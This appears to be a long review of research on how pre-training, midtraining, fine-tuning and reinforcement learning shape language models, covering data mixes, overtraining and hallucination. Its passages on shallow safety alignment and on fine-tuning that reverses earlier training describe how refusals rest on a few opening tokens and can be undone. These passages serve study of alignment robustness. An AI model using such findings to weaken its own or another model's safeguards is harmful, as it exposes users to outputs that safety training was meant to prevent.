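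Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per attempt to 60%, the chance of at least one success in 256 rises only to nearly 100%. A gain on single attempts therefore suggests a new ability if it remains over many attempts, and otherwise suggests better selection among solutions the model could already produce.

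Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

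*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the base model could already solve 23.5% of them with one random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting answers correctly, although 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored format.

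If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour its best answers, better sampling should do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tried this by "sharpening" the base model, which means raising the probability of each whole answer to a power. With a power of 4, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On three tests of mathematics, programming and science, the sharpened base model roughly matched models trained with GRPO.

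The match did not hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, and a base model with 4 billion parameters. They also built a hybrid of the base model and the trained model. The trained model chose the next token where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, and the base model wrote the rest.

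| Method | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, sharpened at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

A hybrid in which the base model borrowed 4% of its tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to recover 35%, probably because it leads the base model into longer and more careful solutions. This looks like selection, though the base model could not have made all the selections by itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed, it solved only 14.7% of the problems. Reinforcement learning had taught the trained model which choices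 to make at those points. It had also made the model's answers somewhat less varied. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

The clearest case of a new ability comes from an artificial language whose rules the researchers knew completely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a small model on strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single symbol, rewarding only well-formed output that ended in the right symbol. They limited answers to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

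On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Fine-tuning the base model on its own successful attempts improved it faster at first but then stalled. Some of those attempts contained invalid steps that happened to lead to a correct answer, and the model copied them along with the valid ones. Reinforcement learning also lowered the probability of steps that were common in failed attempts, so most of the invalid steps disappeared.

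The result also depended on pre-training. The model learned to merge steps only if its pre-training text had contained runs of consecutive reductions. When about the same number of reductions were scattered among other steps, it never learned to merge reliably.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the problems that required merged steps, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels. In both experiments, the length limit made the problems hard, and reinforcement learning added a procedure built from steps the starting model could already carry out.

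Much of the disagreement comes from testing on problems of different difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on 200,000 examples never improved the 128-attempt score on problems of that length, which the base model could already solve. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved the score on longer problems by up to 42%. The base model sometimes solved the 11- to 14-operation problems, so it had successes to learn from.

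The same limit applied to new settings, such as moving from problems about zoos to problems about schools. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training text, but at 1% it succeeded even on the longest problems. The toy model predicts the failure at 0% but not at 0.1%, because its examples come from outside. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own examples, so it gets very little to learn from if it rarely uses the skill in the new setting.

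Cai and colleagues got around this by using a small number of solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems that a model could barely solve or had failed in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the 256-attempt score rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that solutions from a stronger model add abilities.

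Some researchers have looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clearly active by the end. Such features are only indirect evidence of new abilities, though. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that adding arithmetic features directly to a base model produced only a small part of the improvement that reinforcement learning had produced.

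In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between the two stages using chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from a corpus of 54 billion tokens, and used 156,000 puzzles for post-training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out good moves that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened some bad moves.

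When the compute budget was small, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pre-training. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Longer pre-training also made reinforcement learning more productive. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. Later training therefore adds to the strengths of a base model more than it makes up for weaknesses.

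### What fine-tuning leaves in place

If fine-tuning mostly reweights what a base model contains, the older behaviour should be easy to bring back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* by fine-tuning three Llama models in stages and saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained each copy on answers generated by the others. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's answers.

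For Llama 2 7B and a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.202 going forward. Other gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also train on different answers, so part of the difference may exist because some answers are easier to predict. The agreement across 27 comparisons is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

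In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models fine-tuned on the largest number of positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but their positivity also fell fastest once the negative reviews began, and then levelled off. A similar test on safe conversation gave the same result. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

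Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined in a row, where the same pull stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their theory, dataset size corresponds to stiffness. If the pre-training text is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, a small disturbance should worsen the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 10,000 times as quickly as its fit to the pre-training text. The proof depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over texts, and they say this assumption still needs empirical study.

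The toy model gets one of these results wrong. In a mixture, more examples of good behaviour should always make that behaviour harder to reverse, but the models with the most positive training changed fastest. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer the explanation that the adjustment after each example depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. A model that assigns negative reviews a very low probability makes a large error when trained on one, so it changes a lot. In their analysis, the effect is stronger when earlier training has narrowed the model's range of answers, and their experiments on safety training fit that prediction.

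They also found that models returned to the original kind of training recovered the lost behaviour faster than they had first learned it. This held for safety training and for the tone of a text. Later fine-tuning can therefore hide a behaviour, good or bad, without fully erasing it.

Safety training can also be shallow, mostly affecting how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

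Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from base models, which had no safety training, from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training needed only to supply the opening. A comparison of token probabilities confirmed this, because the base and chat models differed far more over the first few tokens of an answer than later on. This is close to what the selection hypothesis predicts, and it means that refusals depend heavily on those first few tokens.

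### Larger and more varied post-training

One objection is that these studies describe small or old kinds of post-training. Ji and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples in their film review test, and the models Qi and colleagues tested are several generations old. The amount of post-training has since grown greatly.

| Models | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 300 billion tokens | 13,000 example answers, rankings for 33,000 prompts, 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning |
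| Arithmetic models | 10 billion tokens | 200,000 reinforcement learning examples |
| Chess models | up to 54 billion tokens | 156,000 puzzles |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion tokens | over 100 million reinforcement learning attempts |

Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning on 10,500 processors over four weeks, or up to about 7 million processor-hours. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's abilities kept improving as compute increased, with no sign of a plateau. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar approach, with a short stage of training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning. For the larger of two models, the reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million, of which 43.8% went to generating attempts, 12.7% to grading them and 43.5% to training. The developers also increased the variety of tasks and software environments used in this training.

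This is good evidence that post-training now does much more than set the style of answers. It does not rule out selection, because even a huge number of attempts can carry little information. If each of Beam's 100 million attempts earned only a pass or a fail, the scores would total at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that getting the best performance from a base model takes megabytes to gigabytes, so improvement over such a long run is compatible with a base model that already had most of what it needed.

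Higher task scores are also weak evidence that good behaviour will last. More training of the same kind might not make it last longer, since the models with the most positive training in Ji and colleagues' experiment changed fastest.

Changing the training method gives better evidence that safety training can go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with staged training. Shallowness is therefore partly a result of the training method, not a fixed limit of post-training.

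A model that has begun a harmful answer may also carry an internal signal that the content is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined internal states partway through harmful answers, at inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The signal became clearer as the answer went on, even though the model kept writing. Post-training would then have to connect this existing signal to what the model does next. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, still think safety training confined to post-training may be shallow, so they insert safety judgements into the pre-training text.

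## When in training the best data should arrive

A developer with a limited amount of excellent text has to decide when to train on it. In the broad recipe, the developer saves it for midtraining and fine-tuning, while in the curated recipe they use it from the first step. A compromise is to mix a small share of it into the broad text throughout pre-training. The order matters because training on new text partly overwrites what a model learned from earlier text. Little training follows the text near the end, so less of what the model learned from it is overwritten, but text at the start can influence how the model learns everything else.

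### How a midtraining stage works

The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training data of its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that pre-training covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining another 100 billion, less than 2% as many.

1. Collect or generate candidate datasets for each skill. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources.
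2. Test each candidate cheaply. Take a saved copy of the model, train it on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, and compare it with a copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web text.
3. Combine the successful candidates into a full mix of 100 billion tokens and train on that.
4. Briefly fine-tune the result to check that the gains survive.
5. Revise the mix and repeat. The team went through five main rounds.

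By the last round, they were also removing passages that matched benchmark questions. They focused on this stage because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

| Midtraining text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, mostly from the top 10% by quality | 27.4 billion | 27% |
| Code, half of it synthetic | 20.0 billion | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 billion | 19% |
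| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | 14% |
| Worked reasoning from other models | 8.3 billion | 8% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 billion | 6% |
| Scientific PDF documents | 5.0 billion | 5% |

The web pages and PDFs keep the mix from differing too much from the pre-training text. Even so, this short stage has a large effect. In one comparison, the final mix gave an average mathematics score of 57.3, while a mix without mathematics, code or worked reasoning gave 27.5. A mix that favoured those three kinds of data reached 60.8, but the score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6.

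Including instructions and worked reasoning raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7, with the total number of tokens unchanged. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the question format. But when the team included the special tokens that separate turns in a chat, the model began producing them in its answers, and its measured score on school mathematics fell from 49.4 to 0. The team then replaced those tokens with ordinary line breaks.

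How the text is organised also matters a little. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, generated 686,000 textbooks for midtraining. Their software collected source passages on a subject, grouped them by topic, planned a table of contents and then wrote each section from the sources. The books made up 16 billion tokens of a 200-billion-token mix for a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

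The model averaged 55.9 on 28 benchmarks with whole books and 54.9 with the same sections as separate documents. Joining sections from different books did no better than keeping them separate. The average was 54.8 with ordinary books and 54.7 with individually reworded source documents. Each figure comes from one run, so a one-point difference is modest evidence. But whole books beat separate sections on 22 of the 28 benchmarks, and they also scored higher in a smaller test with Llama 3 8B.

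Midtraining helps most with subjects that are far from ordinary web text, such as code and mathematics, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). In those subjects, mixing specialised and general text worked better than continuing on specialised text alone, and caused less forgetting. A large share of code worked well when introduced early in training, but a smaller share worked better when code was introduced late, so adding more code could not make up for a late start.

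### Mixing specialised text in from the start

Companies often have a small private dataset, such as legal filings or clinical notes, and fine-tune an existing model on it. In March 2026, a team including several employees of a data curation company argued that this often costs more than it saves. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiments are detailed enough to judge on their merits.

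The team pre-trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general text. For others, 0.1% to 5% of the tokens came from a specialised collection of 300 million tokens. At 5%, training went through the collection about 33 times. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same collection, stopping when the loss on unseen specialised text began to rise. The table compares models pre-trained with and without specialised text.

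| Specialised text | Reduction in final loss | Pre-training tokens needed for equal loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

For proofs, the smaller model with early exposure beat a model three times its size that had seen proofs only in fine-tuning. Early exposure also raised scores by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of the MATH test and up to 4 on music theory.

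The likely explanation is overfitting. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on the specialised text, and after about five passes its loss on unseen text starts to rise. In pre-training, the general text around the specialised documents makes them harder to memorise, so the model can go through them dozens of times. It then has less to learn in fine-tuning, so it changes less and forgets less general knowledge. Mixing 10% general text into fine-tuning helped the other models, but not enough to catch up.

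There is still a limit to repetition. The team fitted the loss on unseen specialised text after *T* pre-training tokens with the formula

loss = A / *T*ᵃ + C + G × *T*ᵍ,

where the other letters are constants that depend on the setup. The first two terms are the loss on the training text, which keeps falling. The last is the gap between training text and unseen text, which keeps growing. A larger specialised share makes both happen faster. In the music experiments, a 10% share was best for runs under 30 billion tokens, while 2% was best beyond about 240 billion.

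Very small collections should come late in training. With 30 million tokens of music, the best result came from a 1% share in the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training, which is about seven passes through the collection. A 0.1% share over the whole run gave about the same number of passes but did worse. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even when the music came late.

The benefit is also larger when the web text covers less of the subject. In a test on translation from English to Japanese, early exposure to translated sentences lowered the final loss by about 2% when 10% of the other text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only 0.1% was. This agrees with the finding that midtraining helps most with unfamiliar subjects. However, the main comparison is with models that saw no specialised text before fine-tuning, so a good midtraining stage might produce much of the same gain for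 the larger collections as well.

### Whether more fine-tuning can replace early reasoning data

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about reasoning data, meaning worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. They pre-trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One had no dedicated reasoning data. In the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the text. One of these drew it from a large, varied set of 336 billion tokens, another from a small, high-quality set of 1.2 million examples, and the third from both. The team then fine-tuned the models on 4.8 million reasoning examples.

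| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average before fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 |
| None, with twice as much fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so only scores within a column are comparable. Doubling the fine-tuning data closed part of the gap, but the model without early reasoning data still scored below all the others. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap either. After it, the model pre-trained on both sets averaged 56.7, compared with 37.9 for the one pre-trained without reasoning data. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, the scores were 45.2% and 12.3%, respectively.

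The amounts of data were very unequal, though. A 20% share of a trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, much of it from a varied set that the plain model may never have seen at any stage. The comparison using the small high-quality set is more evenly matched, because that set was also used for fine-tuning. With that set, early exposure beat doubled fine-tuning by only 3.3 points, even though filling 200 billion tokens from 1.2 million examples required many repeats. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the amount and variety of reasoning data, and fine-tuning can accommodate little of either.

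Moving the varied set into fine-tuning did not work. Models that already had reasoning data in pre-training averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small high-quality set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large varied one. Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters most in pre-training and quality most in fine-tuning. They did not test a midtraining stage, so their results support adding reasoning data before fine-tuning but do not show that it must be there from the first step.

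### Starting with synthetic sequences

An extreme version of putting curated data first is to train a model on artificial sequences before any natural language. Strings of matching brackets, for example, might teach the model to track structure over long distances and so help it learn language faster. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions.

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested training on brackets, patterns from cellular automata (grids whose cells change by a fixed rule), a synthetic task about looking up names, and computer code. At equal compute, none gave a lower loss on natural language than training on natural language alone. This held even when only 100 million tokens of natural text were available and the alternative to using other data was to repeat them. It also held for the two types of sequence tested in their longest run,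 which trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, 1% of them synthetic.

They also found a weakness in earlier positive results. When they repeated one experiment with cellular automata, synthetic training lowered perplexity by 5.4%, a similar benefit to the one reported. They then changed the scale of the random numbers used to initialize the model's token embeddings. This improved the model without synthetic data by 9.0%, and the benefit of the synthetic stage disappeared. Adding synthetic training to a fixed amount of natural text helped with 50 or 100 million natural tokens, but with a well-chosen starting scale the benefit was gone by 1 billion.

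Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 65 million tokens generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random parameters, and then on about 1.6 billion tokens of web text. They had replaced up to 15% of the web passages with random tokens. The model needed up to 49% less web text to match one trained without the synthetic stage. Smaller models gained more as the noise increased, and they also gained on naturally noisy web pages.

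The extra compute does not explain the disagreement. The synthetic stage was only about 4% as long as the main one, so counting it lowers the largest saving from 49% to about 45%. An equally long first stage of ordinary web text did not help much either. Noise explains only part of the disagreement, because the synthetic stage also helped when the team added no noise.

The length of training is a more likely reason. The model in the noise study was trained on only 1.6 tokens of web text per parameter, compared with 57 in the longest run by Stern and colleagues. They also saw gains only when natural text was very scarce. The two studies also used different sequences, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether a different starting scale would reduce their gain. Their method may be worth trying for a language with little text, most of it noisy, but there is no good evidence that it would help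 in a normal full-size run.

Forgetting may be one reason there was no lasting benefit. Stern and colleagues found that their models began to get worse at predicting brackets, automata and code as soon as training switched to natural language. Devoting 5% of every batch to the same material prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' language. These sequences are very different from textbooks, so the experiments do not directly test a curriculum that starts with good prose.

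### Can pre-training go on too long?

The effect of late data also depends on the model that pre-training has produced, and longer pre-training can make that model harder to improve. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training was better than the copy with 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, the 3-trillion-token copy was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a science test, roughly level with a copy that had seen only 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

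Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. They prove a version of this for a simple network that learns patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If random noise then disturbs the parameters, learning a further pattern of strength σ changes the final loss by at least

(*n* − σ) × σ,

where *n* grows with the amount of noise. Suppose *n* is 0.5. A pattern of strength 0.3 then adds at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the loss, so the model would have been better off without it. Strong patterns can survive the disturbance, but a long enough run eventually reaches weak ones that cost more than they contribute.

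The practical risk is less clear. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has shown, the larger model would not reach the same point until about 17 trillion tokens.

A later study, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), attributes much of the problem to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pre-training so that the model can settle, but the study found that this also makes small changes to the model's parameters more harmful. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly at the point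 in pre-training where its developers had begun lowering the rate.

They recommend fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns the task. Among models that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, those trained with smaller learning rates had forgotten less. Shortening or skipping the learning rate decay in pre-training may also help. Their evidence is mostly correlational and comes mainly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

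The learning rate is probably not the whole cause. In controlled tests with models of up to 90 million parameters, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero at the end of every run, and longer runs still produced more sensitive models. Whatever the cause, the problem grows with the size of the changes fine-tuning has to make, which is a reason to introduce some of the fine-tuning material earlier.

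### What to put late in a single full run

A developer who can afford only one full run can still test several data mixes for the end of it, starting each attempt from the same saved model. At Olmo 3's proportions, training on a complete midtraining mix costs less than 2% as much as pre-training. Mistakes in the first few trillion tokens are far more expensive to correct, so the safest plan is to spend most of the run on broad, reasonably filtered text and leave the choices that need testing until late in the run.

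The late mix should be rich in mathematics, code, worked reasoning, and questions with good answers. A short stage on this data can greatly improve these skills, which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can then build on. About a third of Olmo 3's mix was still web pages and documents, and that share is a sensible starting point for protecting general knowledge. The mix should also include a sample of the later fine-tuning data, formatted as ordinary text without special chat tokens. Specialist collections of a few tens of millions of tokens should also wait until this stage, because a model overfits them if it sees them throughout a long run.

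If the developer has hundreds of millions of tokens on a subject the web barely covers, the evidence favours making them 1% to 5% of the mix from the beginning (closer to 1% for longer runs) and using them again in fine-tuning. Large, varied collections of reasoning data should also be added before fine-tuning, which is too short for the model to absorb them. These recommendations are for teaching knowledge and skill, and the best time for safety examples or text about AI systems may be different.

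## Factual errors under each way of training

A developer who trains only on curated text can check much of it for mistakes, which nobody can do for trillions of tokens of web pages. But a model trained on error-free text would still make many errors, because false text is only one cause of false answers. Another cause is that facts are missing from the training data, and strict selection can leave out more of them.

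### Why true text does not guarantee true answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why models would hallucinate even if their training text were perfect. The team published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their argument about pre-training has four premises.

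1. Every statement in the training text is true. This favours the curated recipe, since false statements could only add errors.
2. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true from false. Any model can act as a judge, by accepting a statement if the model's probability for it is above a cut-off. The cut-off is 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements.
3. A base model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it accepts have about the same total probability in its output as in the training distribution. If they did not, scaling their probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so pre-training tends to remove any gap.
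4. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday.

To measure how well the model judges, they imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudged share − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with the model's own writing. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but if the model accepts it, the model also writes it with a probability above 1/E. The other possible mistake is to reject true statements. A calibrated model still has to give the rejected group its full share of probability. The true statements in that group can take at most 1/E each, so most of the probability goes to false ones.

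For example, if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's result that the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose the training text has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday is not in the training text. A model that guesses a date for each of these people will almost always be wrong, so about 20% of the birthdays it gives will be false.

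The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ once-only share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training statements. In this example it comes to about 18%, minus δ. With only a million statements it would be about 8%, so the guarantee is weak for small collections. For the capitals of countries, which nearly all appear many times, the once-only share is about zero, so the bound sets no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

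Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because the proof already allows for such answers. The SYNTH corpus, for example, includes many refusals and hedged replies. The largest model trained on it often declined to answer questions about subjects outside the corpus's source articles, but it still made many false claims when it did answer.

SYNTH also uses every source passage 100 times, so few of its facts appear only once. The theory gives little reason to expect errors on the subjects such a corpus covers. But it assumes that questions come from the same source as the training text, and users also ask about things the corpus leaves out. A curated corpus can therefore make a model more accurate on the subjects it covers but leave more gaps elsewhere.

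### How well the theory holds up

The theory began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or answers of "I don't know". Without an extra assumption about unseen facts, it left open whether enough training text could eliminate hallucinations. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved without that assumption that more text alone cannot eliminate them if a model produces statements outside its training data. A model that only repeated its training text could avoid such errors, but it could not write anything new.

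Their proof still treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules and work out sums it has never seen. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes this as the difference between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules.

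Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a case their bound does not explain. Titles of books and papers usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also stress that the bound applies only to base models. For example, a program that used a table of answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

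Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed below the share of facts that appeared once because the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the bound.

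They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, with similar results. Repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, without reducing its accuracy. In GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. These results are too mixed to recommend a particular schedule, but they suggest that removing every duplicate can make a model less reliable on facts.

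The largest models store many rare facts that they have trouble recalling. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts tested and 94.5% of the rare ones. The gap between popular and rare facts was far larger when the model had to recall stored facts without reasoning first. Recall was also harder when a question presented a fact in a different form from the one the model had learned. Rewriting rare facts in several forms might therefore help even a model that has already seen them.

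### Why post-training leaves some errors in place

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

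They also tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, then compared its two answers and declined to answer if they differed. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
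| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so models using it would score lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cost of a mistake in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth

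*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. When the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better to decline every question.

These results show that accuracy scores discourage caution, but they don't show how much of today's hallucination those scores cause. Developers can change the incentive in their own training without waiting for new benchmarks. Reflection, for example, gave Beam half a point for declining, which sets a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. The right threshold is harder to choose in ordinary use, because people rarely say how serious a mistake would be for them.

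### What strict selection does to rare facts

Teaching a model to decline questions makes it more reliable, but it can answer them only if it has learned the relevant facts, and rare facts are easy to filter out. The strict DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1% of the text that Mohri and colleagues sampled. If 50 pages mention a fact and a filter keeps each page with a probability of 2.1%, about one page survives on average, and there is a 35% chance that none does. With RefinedWeb's looser rules, which keep 13%, the chance of losing every page is about 0.1%. Real filters do not choose at random, so the odds are better than this for a fact in an encyclopedia and worse for one in a badly written forum post. Training for more epochs can strengthen the model's memory of the facts that survive, but it can't restore those the filter removed.

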